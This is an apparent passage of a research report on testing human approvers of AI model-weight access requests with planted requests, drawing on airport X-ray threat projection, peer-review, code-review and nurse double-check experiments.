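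Testers also need to block a planted request's side effects. Houston used staff members' fingerprints in its mock cases and submitted them only as property and nonviolent crimes, because its examiners search prints from such crimes in a local database and not in state or national ones. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, laboratories said that one of their main difficulties with blind testing was keeping test results from going out as real ones. Approving a planted access request might likewise enrol someone in training, bill another team or add an entry to a report to a regulator.

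The interlock must not give attackers a way to gain access. Marking a request as a test should only block access. It should never let the request skip an approver, silence an alarm or stay out of the log, because an attacker could then label a real request as a test. Removing an entry from the list could also turn an approved test into a real grant, so entries should be permanent, and an approval given during a test should never become valid. If the engineer later needs Model A's weights, she can file a new request.

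### Who knows, and what happens if an attack is real

Only a few people should know about a test in advance: the tester, the engineer who lets the tester use her name, whoever runs the access system and can confirm the interlock, and one security team member per shift. The approver shouldn't know, and neither should any manager who might warn the approver.

The test needs a register, completed before it begins. Each entry should give the request's exact number and text, the requester, the start and end times, the interlock and the expected answer. Someone outside the testing team should hold the register, with timestamps that the testers can't alter. A Slovak airport security test, in which officials planted explosives on a passenger, shows what happens without such a record. Fox News' *Slovak officials admit planting explosives on innocent flier in security test* reports that the officer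 told his superiors two days late. The Irish and Slovak governments then disagreed about how many bags had contained test items, with the Irish saying they had heard of nine passengers and the Slovaks insisting on one.

When an approver escalates a suspicious request, the security team should treat it as real until the person on duty finds its exact number in the register. Knowing that a test is running that week is not enough, because an attacker who hears about the tests could file a request during one and hope that everyone dismisses it as part of the test. If the number matches but the engineer's account is doing something outside the script, such as logging in from another country, the security team should cancel the test, suspend the account and investigate.

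Outsiders may need a way to confirm a test too. Slovak authorities sent a message about the explosives, but it reached a baggage-handling company, which said nothing in it suggested an emergency. When Slovak police phoned Dublin airport three days later, Irish police couldn't be sure the call was official. An AI company that rents computing from a cloud provider should agree with the provider on a contact and a way to verify callers before the first test.

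A request must count as a test only if it was entered in the register before submission, no matter who vouches for it later. Otherwise, an employee caught asking for too much can claim that he was checking whether anyone would notice, and a manager whose team approved a bad request can call it an exercise. Accepting such excuses hides a possible theft and removes a real failure to catch a bad request from the record. The testers should also have to report every registered test, including those with embarrassing results.

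### Revealing the test and debriefing

Telling an approver the same day that a request was a test helps her learn, because she still remembers what she was thinking, but it also lets word spread before her colleagues have answered their own requests. A reasonable compromise is to finish a small batch of tests quickly and then tell everyone in it. An approver who escalates a test should be told immediately, though, so that she doesn't worry about a break-in.

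The debrief should be private, and it should start with what she saw. The tester may learn that the role's description was cut off on a small screen, in which case the miss belongs to the software. In one Houston case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint work. The laboratory responded by having the technicians who deliver the evidence check the box as well. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes a similar line on failures of oversight generally, calling for an investigation of root causes before anyone blames the person at the controls. (The EDPS supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.)

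The tester should also ask whether the approver suspected a test. At the Houston laboratory, analysts who correctly identify a mock case get a Starbucks gift card, and a wrong guess costs them a dollar. The laboratory learned a lot about what gave its mock cases away, but Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An approver who hunts for tests may miss a real bad request that doesn't look like one. A company that copies the idea should require approvers to decide on each request as usual and report any suspicion separately. It should also take care over consent and morale, especially if the tests continue for years.

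Finally, the tester confirms that nobody received any access, and marks the requests in the log so that a later investigator doesn't mistake them for an attempted theft. The engineer's file also needs a note explaining that she was helping with the test, because the log now shows her requesting the weights of every model.

### Reliance drills, and when a live test is too dangerous

The closest published proposal is the reliance drill, from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). A reliance drill deliberately makes an AI system worse to see whether its user follows its advice on a problem she would have solved better alone. In OpenAI's AccessManager, for example, a drill could make the language model suggest a role that is too broad.

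Investigators first decide how to impair the AI, then assess the risk, run the drill, look for collateral harm and correct any over-reliance they find. If they don't know in advance how serious a mistake the test needs, Hunter and colleagues recommend using mistakes with a range of severity, because missing an obvious error is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a small one. Corrections start with a warning and can escalate to a training course or, if the whole workplace keeps failing, removing the AI. Investigators should also check whether users have become anxious, started to reject good advice, or switched to AI tools that nobody monitors.

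A drill alone can't quite show that an approver trusted the software too much, which the definition requires. An approver who accepts an overly broad role may not know what the role opens and would have chosen the same one herself. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to see how similar people do without the AI. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with such a group, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The trial seems not to have been run. Anthropic's experiment was much larger, but each participant saw only one planted command, so it couldn't show whether a drill makes people more careful afterwards.

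Three publications recommend or suggest testing reviewers with planted errors, but none gives evidence that the tests work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors, called canaries, in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained. The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer could turn it into a performance review, and that people may start focusing on their score. *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's (ICO) guidance on AI, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, but only where the test harms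 neither their performance nor any member of the public.

Hunter and colleagues say that an unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but that investigators should give up realism for safety where time is short, decisions are irreversible or little else would stop a mistake. In their medical example, an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients would insert an error into about one email in a thousand. The system would block sending during the drill, and doctors could suspend drills when an email was urgent. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment.

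Although nobody can undo a theft of weights, a false request for weight access is closer to the doctors' emails than to the nuclear case, as long as the interlock really works. In nuclear command, false information is dangerous in itself, because an officer who believes it may act in ways that no interlock covers. An approver who believes a false access request can do little except approve it, and a good interlock stops that approval from taking effect. A company that can't show that its interlock works should test its approvers on a separate copy of the approval system, and accept that they will probably be more careful there than in their usual work.

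## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Screeners, the security officers who read X-ray images of baggage, face planted tests on almost every shift. Airports call the technique threat image projection. The planted gun exists only in the image, so a screener who misses it lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. At one European airport, researchers compared screeners' scores on planted threats with how often the same people caught testers carrying real ones.

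### How the software plants a threat

The X-ray machine stores a library of images of guns, knives and bombs. When a passenger's bag goes through, the software occasionally merges one of these images into the picture of the bag at a random position. It has to match the image's colour and brightness to the belongings it overlaps. The screener sees a single picture and presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item.

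Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe the messages that give a screener immediate feedback. If she catches a planted item, she gets a message confirming it. The item then disappears, and she examines the bag again because the passenger may have packed a real weapon too. If she doesn't react to a planted item within a set time, she gets a message that she missed one. If she raises an alarm over a bag with no planted item, she gets a message that nothing was planted, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

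The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began installing the system at large airports in 2000. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, an FAA adviser said the idea was about ten years old but ordinary computers had only just become fast enough. The agency planned to have 1,200 machines at 454 airports by the end of 2002, each with at least 350 threat images. In that early version, if a screener missed a threat image, the conveyor belt stopped and the screener had to search the bag. The FAA also hoped to use the scores to set performance standards for the companies that ran checkpoints.

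Many countries now require the technique. Under EU rules, a screener whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). The United States has a similar rule for monthly scores. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results.

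### Planted items and whole prepared bags

Planting an item in a passenger's bag gives a catch rate but no usable false alarm rate, the equivalent of the false rejection rate. Screeners also correctly stop bags for large bottles of liquid or for laptops that passengers should have taken out. The system counts these as rejected bags too, so its records don't separate them from false alarms. An overcautious screener who stops every third bag could therefore still score very well.

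Some airports instead show the screener a complete X-ray image of a bag that staff packed with a weapon and scanned earlier. The software inserts it between images of real bags. Staff can review the prepared images beforehand and discard any that seem odd or too easy. They can also include prepared bags with nothing prohibited in them, which work much like matched controls. Any alarm on one of those is false, so the airport can measure how often screeners raise false alarms as well as how often they catch weapons.

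The drawback is that the prepared image has to match any bag the screener can see. An image of a suitcase won't match a rucksack on the belt, so this method suits checked baggage, which the screener usually doesn't see. Access requests don't have this problem because the approver sees only the request and its supporting records, and the tester can write all of those.

### Why screeners miss rare threats

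Passengers almost never carry real bombs, and people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

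Catch rates may be much lower for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study why people miss rare targets. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before raising an alarm, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported bigger increases in the evidence people wanted, so journals may have favoured striking results and the true effect may be smaller. Professionals seemed no less prone to the effect than novices.

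When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

A screener who needs more evidence before flagging a bag catches fewer threats but also raises fewer false alarms. An approver with the same problem would probably be popular, because she would turn away fewer honest colleagues.

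Researchers have mostly failed to remove the effect. In simple searches, many misses are slips by people who have grown used to pressing the "nothing there" button, and letting them correct their answers fixes those. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that this doesn't help in harder searches. Forcing people to search for longer doesn't help there either, so a compulsory waiting period before each approval would probably do little for a company.

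### Whether planted threats improve detection

If rarity causes the misses, planting threats should reduce them, because it makes threats less rare. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. In that one, people searched 1,000 X-ray images, 2% of which contained a target, without learning whether their answers were right. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people whether they were right during the bursts. Participants then missed targets no more often in the 2% stretches than in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising weapons.

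Wolfe's group got more encouraging results in a later experiment with trained airport screeners, who worked through five sets of bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. The screeners did better on that set and kept the improvement in the fifth, when weapons were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Chen and Howe add that these screeners got better at telling threats from harmless objects. In other experiments, the benefit of a burst of threats faded within a few dozen images, which is a good reason to spread planted threats over the whole shift, as airports do.

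Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of the displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback on the student's answer. The students found more of the Ts in the original displays than they did without the extra ones, and still raised very few false alarms.

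The benefit was narrow, though. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved at finding each letter roughly in proportion to how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted letters drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes but didn't lead them to inspect more of the display. Wolfe's group had similarly found that people who often saw one kind of tool as a decoy got better at finding a rare tool, but that frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. A screener who mostly meets planted handguns may therefore get better at spotting handguns but not explosives.

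Chen and Howe tested whether one person reading with planted targets would do better than the Australian practice of having two people read each breast scan. Volunteers searched for fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours, and planted discs raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the planted discs, volunteers caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots. The study had only about a dozen first readers in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

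These experiments used far more targets than any checkpoint does, which is a bigger problem for airports. Becker and colleagues planted enough targets to raise the share of displays containing one from 10% to 25%. Airports plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, which laboratory researchers would count as low prevalence. Results from the search game give some hope that raising the rate from almost zero to a few per cent makes a difference, but those rates were for single items, and airports spread their few per cent across a library of hundreds. None of these studies compared a checkpoint that plants threats with one that doesn't. Planted threats plausibly keep screeners alert, but there is much better evidence that they measure screeners' performance.

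### Four years of scores and real weapons

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers cabin baggage checks at a European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The airport's 728 screeners responded to 1,199,838 planted threats. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags, so the screeners must have looked at roughly 41 million images. They knew the airport was monitoring them this way.

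Buser and colleagues first asked how many planted threats it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. One screener may get a pistol lying flat on a jumper, while another gets a knife seen edge-on behind a laptop. With enough images, this luck evens out. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. To estimate it, they split each screener's images at random into two halves, checked how closely the two scores agreed across all screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times.

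About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. Psychologists usually accept 0.7 for comparing groups or for a first impression of an individual. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for somebody, such as compulsory retraining. The number of images needed rose sharply over the four years:

| Reliability wanted | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners with too few images, last half-year |
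|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

The scores became less reliable because screeners caught more of the planted threats. When nearly everybody scores above 90%, the scores differ little from one screener to the next. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its image library each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had just got used to the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average catch rate gets close to 90%.

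By the end of the four years, four out of five screeners had still seen too few planted threats for their scores to reach the reliability that experts recommend before retraining anyone. But reliability measures how well the scores rank screeners against each other, and the random error in each score shrank over that period. A screener who falls far below a fixed pass mark may therefore still need help, even if the scores can't separate colleagues at 93% from those at 95%.

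The researchers then checked whether screeners with better scores on planted threats also caught more real prohibited items. The airport regularly recruited people to carry such items through security, and the analysis used 1,184 of these covert tests in which the item was in a bag. Screeners caught 79% of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of catching the item. Starting from 79%, that means a catch rate of roughly 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the average and 72% for a screener one standard deviation below it.

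This is good evidence that planted threats measure a real skill, though earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study cited by Buser and colleagues found a moderate correlation between planted-threat and covert-test results in one set of data and none in another. Buser and colleagues averaged each screener's planted-threat scores over the six months before and the six months after the covert test, so their result is not strictly a prediction. They also adjusted for the difficulty of each covert test, which the airport's quality team reassessed after learning the outcome. If the team tended to rate a test as hard because a screener had failed it, the estimate could be slightly off.

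Screeners scored higher on planted threats than in covert tests, so an airport whose screeners catch 90% of planted threats should expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones. The size of the drop depends on how well the carrier hides the weapon. At the airport studied, the odds of detection in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. Other airports may do much worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

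Buser and colleagues don't think planted images can replace covert tests, partly because a planted image can't test a pat-down or a hand search. They also warn that a screener who has only ever met planted threats may relax when she flags something that looks like a bomb and the machine reports that it planted nothing, even though that message should make her more worried.

### Tells in the planted images

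One possible reason for the inflated scores is that screeners recognise the planted images as fakes. In a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners, then had 51 others rate 600 planted images from an airport's machines. In 17% of the images the weapon was in an impossible place, such as halfway through the solid heel of a shoe. In 15% it lay at an unnatural angle, for instance tilted when everything around it lay flat. Overall, 24% of the images had at least one of these signs of being fake.

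The raters also thought that 26% of the images showed something no terrorist would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, they judged 34% of the images unrealistic. The problem was mostly with trays of loose belongings, where 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. Flaws are harder to spot in a packed bag because an X-ray doesn't show which object lies above which. None of the nine screeners had noticed clues outside the image, such as a short delay while the software worked.

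It was still unclear whether these artifacts helped screeners find the planted weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 other screeners the same 600 images, and versions with the weapon removed, in a simulated shift. Weapons in impossible places were no easier to find. The researchers suggest that a screener has to notice a bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe. Weapons at odd angles were easier to find, probably because an object at an unusual angle draws attention before the screener recognizes it.

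The effect on the overall score was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that an odd angle lowered the miss rate for an image by 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this tell, so removing it would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to about 12.8%. The estimate depends on their statistical model being right about which image features affect which others, and the raters could only report tells they consciously noticed.

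The researchers also point out that screeners who relied only on odd angles would catch about one planted threat in six, whereas the airport's screeners caught 88%. The screeners therefore can't have relied on tells alone, though some may still have used a tell whenever there was one.

Easy images distorted the scores far more than tells did. When the researchers left out images of nearly empty bags and trays, the catch rate fell by about ten percentage points. Somebody smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the lower rate is probably more relevant. But screeners might stop looking carefully at simple trays if airports never planted threats in them, so Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend only reducing the number planted there.

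### What carries over to access requests

The biggest difference is volume. The average screener in Buser and colleagues' study saw 345 planted threats every six months, at a rate of 2.9%, which implies about 12,000 bags. Suppose an approver handles 20 requests a month for model weights. At the same rate, she would get about seven planted requests a year and take more than 14 years to reach 100. If the company sent her 100 in six months instead, almost half the requests in her queue would be planted. A company can pool results from all its approvers to estimate how well they do as a group, but it can't rank individual approvers the way an airport ranks its screeners.

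The tasks also differ, because a screener searches a picture for a shape she knows, while an approver usually has all the relevant words in front of her, or one click away, and has to judge whether they fit together. Rarity may not affect this judgement in the same way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include more borderline items. With feedback, they narrowed it instead and missed more of the rare items, as in baggage searches.

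Approvers seldom find out whether an approval was a mistake, so they are more like the people in the baggage experiments who got no feedback. After years of proper requests, they might start objecting to trivial faults rather than approving everything. Anthropic's suspicion that people stop being careful when almost nothing they review is malicious could still be right, but the baggage experiments support it only weakly. Tests in which reviewers read code, manuscripts or requests are better evidence.

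An airport can give feedback instantly because the planted threat disappears and nobody else sees it. Approvers could warn each other, so their feedback usually has to wait until a batch of tests is finished. The delay may not matter much, since Becker and colleagues found that their planted letters helped mainly by making targets seem more common, not through feedback. Instant feedback may even do some harm if most of it confirms that nothing was wrong. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image strengthened the prevalence effect. They found no such effect for summaries after a block of images, although those results all came from a single publication.

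The lessons about test design carry over best from airports to approvals. Practice at spotting one kind of fault may not help approvers spot another, which is one more reason to plant several kinds. Signs that a request was planted matter, but the tester should worry more about whether her planted requests are too easy to catch. A request for the weights of every model, with "need access" as the reason, is as easy to spot as a gun lying on top of a purse. If approvers catch 95% of requests like that, the company still knows very little about how they would handle one that a thief had prepared carefully.

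## What planted-error experiments found about reviewers, alone and in pairs

Researchers have planted errors in commands, manuscripts, code and medicines, and reviewers' catch rates have ranged from 3% to more than 80%. A company that wants better approvers needs to know why the rates varied so much.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The experiment closest to access approval is Anthropic's test with swapped permission prompts, published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and the test replaced a routine command with a dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

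Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Getting used to clicking "approve" could explain the drop. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. An approver of weight requests rarely answers 50 in one sitting, so the early figure, though still very low, is probably the better guide to how she would perform.

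The testers had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and a deleted folder wouldn't have hurt them. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They all faced the same broad kind of fault, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed, for example, a role that granted slightly too much access. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, they could only slightly distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

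Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low human score, because it published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default. A study with real projects and a less interested sponsor might well find a higher human catch rate, though the rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the automated check. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the weakness isn't limited to paid testers, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

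The most useful numbers for a company with several layers of approval are the ones that show who caught what:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it let through. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. So the commands that got past the check were also harder for testers to catch, and the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, barely more than the check alone.

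### Journal reviewers who miss most errors and still reject the paper

Before a medical journal publishes a study, it asks outside experts to look for mistakes. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a leading British medical journal. The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors inserted in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, although some of them had received training by then. Not everyone reviewed every paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishers, reports between 418 and 522 reviewers per paper.

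*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier article on the same trial by Schroter, Black and colleagues, reports that reviewers usually recommended rejection even though they missed most of the major errors. Untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, or 24%, but recommended rejection 76% of the time, which was the right answer for papers that bad. Reviewers in the two trained groups averaged about three errors and recommended rejection 84% and 92% of the time. The error counts that people often cite as proof that peer review doesn't work therefore understate how often these reviewers made the right decision.

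Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of 300 reviewers in a BMJ test with eight inserted errors, of which no reviewer found more than five. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she wrote that she had told the journal the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She had listed three of the flaws and offered to write more if anyone wanted it, but nobody asked. She suspects that many reviewers would likewise "fire a quick paragraph" and return to their own work. Her review missed at least five of the eight errors, even though she had done everything she needed to do as an approver.

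An access test should therefore score the approver's decision rather than the number of defects she finds. Once she sees that a recruiter's account has asked for model weights, she has no reason to check whether the task is still open, and she shouldn't lose points for stopping there. Planting only one defect in each request mostly avoids this problem, because an approver who misses the defect has no other good reason to refuse.

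The 76% may still overstate how well the reviewers judged the papers, because the trial included no sound paper to show how often they reject good work. But reviewers who found errors did tend to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues report that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted its biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

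Reviewers may also be less critical of a paper whose conclusion they like. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors when it had not worked, and rated the identical methods higher when it had. An approver might be just as lenient with a request from a project that the whole company hopes will succeed, and a tester who plants faults only in dull requests would miss this.

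### Code reviewers who don't look, and those who don't know

A reviewer may miss a fault because she wasn't looking for it or because she wouldn't have recognised it. Larissa Braz, a software researcher at the University of Zurich, and her colleagues found a simple way to tell which.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review code for managing staff holidays. The reviewers didn't know the study was about security. For 80 of them, the code contained a well-known flaw called SQL injection. The code put whatever a user typed straight into a database command, so an attacker could type their own commands. Of these 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) noticed the flaw. The other 66 got a less well-known flaw with the same root cause. Their code accepted a number without checking its limits, and a user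 could gain by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) of them noticed this flaw.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the textbook flaw, 13 now found it, and of the 52 who had missed the other flaw, seven did. The remaining 60 never found theirs. Some lacked the knowledge to find it. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which some people mistook for the security flaw.

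A company can copy this second look. When an approver approves a planted request, the tester can tell her that something is wrong with it and ask her to reread it before revealing the fault. If she finds the fault within a minute, she knew enough to catch it but wasn't looking. If she can't find it, more vigilance won't help her, and the company should explain the roles better or put more information on the screen.

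In a follow-up, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether it helps to say in advance what reviewers should look for. The code had two planted flaws. One wrote sensitive personal data into an error log. The other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers assigned 150 reviewers at random to four sets of instructions:

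| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A one-sentence instruction made a very large difference, but the checklists had no additional effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the data leak worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about that mistake. A reviewer who missed the use of MD5 explained that he "would assume there would be some separate security assessment".

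The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and about two thirds of the people who opened the study never finished it. Instructed reviewers may also have raised more false alarms, which the table doesn't include. But the size of the effect suggests that a low catch rate can largely reflect what reviewers think their job is. An approver who thinks she is confirming a colleague's need for access may read the stated reason closely and never ask what else the role allows. A standing line on the approval screen, such as "Check that this role opens nothing the task doesn't need", would take almost no effort to add. It should appear on every request, because a reminder shown only on planted requests would give them away.

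### Mistakes that appear to come from software

Approvers increasingly check proposals from software, as OpenAI's do when a language model suggests a role. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how people treat such suggestions in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

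When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' marks ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an AI had given the original. The difference was 22% in the researchers' regression and 14% in the plain averages, which were 1.59 points off with the AI label and 1.39 with the human label. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the study from one author's university, adds that the teachers least likely to correct a harsh AI mark were young, had postgraduate degrees and felt confident with technology. The staff of an AI company would roughly fit that description.

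The teachers gave the AI extra deference only when it marked too harshly. In access requests, a harsh mark is like a software recommendation to refuse a good request, and a generous mark is like a recommendation to approve a bad one. The study therefore gives some reason to fear that approvers will turn away honest colleagues because software flagged them, but little reason to fear that they will trust lenient software more than a lenient colleague.

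Even when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them, they left an average error of nearly half the original three points. Some may have thought the five answers deserved unequal weight, but teachers seem to have moved their own marks towards any mark already on the page. Software can also reduce the work people do without changing whose judgement they prefer. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, yet made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

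### Whether two nurses catch more than one

To catch errors that one reviewer would miss, many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose before a patient receives it, a practice very similar to a two-person rule. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring the second check, partly because of the results of a trial she led.

The trial, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 two-hour simulations. In each simulation, two nurses gave some sets of medicines after a single check and others after an independent double check, in which each nurse separately checks the drug, dose and other details. The researchers randomised the order and planted errors that gave the nurses 640 chances to catch one. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks, which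 took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

To judge whether that is a good return on a second nurse, one needs to know what a perfectly independent second nurse would add. A single check misses 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%. The pair should therefore catch:

1 − 0.337² = 88.6%

The second nurse could have added 22 percentage points and actually added 11. The same calculation for junior and senior nurses shows where the rest went:

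| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | What unrelated misses would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the ideal. Early-career nurses gained nothing from a second check, and the small drop in their catch rate could be chance. The last column is calculated as if both members of a pair were equally good, so it is only a rough guide if junior nurses sometimes worked with senior ones.

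One explanation for the shortfall is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In the trial, early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first, knowing a colleague would follow. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to catch planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure presumably describes each nurse's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors than single nurses did.

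Loafing on that scale explains only part of the gap. If each nurse's catch rate fell by a tenth, from 66.3% to about 60%, and their misses were otherwise unrelated, a pair would still catch about 84%, six points more than the pairs actually caught.

The likeliest candidate is that some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that half the planted errors are easy, and a nurse catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard, and she catches 37.6%. Her overall catch rate is still 66.3%. A second nurse who works just as hard brings the pair to almost 100% on the easy errors but only 61% on the hard ones, which averages out at 80%. In general, if m is the average miss rate and V is the variance of the miss rate from one error to the next, two equally skilled people who don't influence each other will catch:

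1 − (m² + V)

V is zero if every error is equally hard to catch and positive otherwise, so differences in difficulty can only lower the figure. The dangerous commands that got past both Anthropic's software and its testers are an example of this. The solution is to choose reviewers who find different errors hard to catch. A colleague from the engineer's project would know that the task doesn't involve Model B, and someone from the security team would know that the role allows copying.

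Other studies of nurses leave the size of the benefit very uncertain. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a US health agency's summary of an earlier simulation, reports that double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check identified planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to rely on a single check. The gain is larger than we would expect if the two nurses' misses were unrelated, but with so few pairs it could easily be luck. Four pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality, one of which linked double checks to fewer errors.

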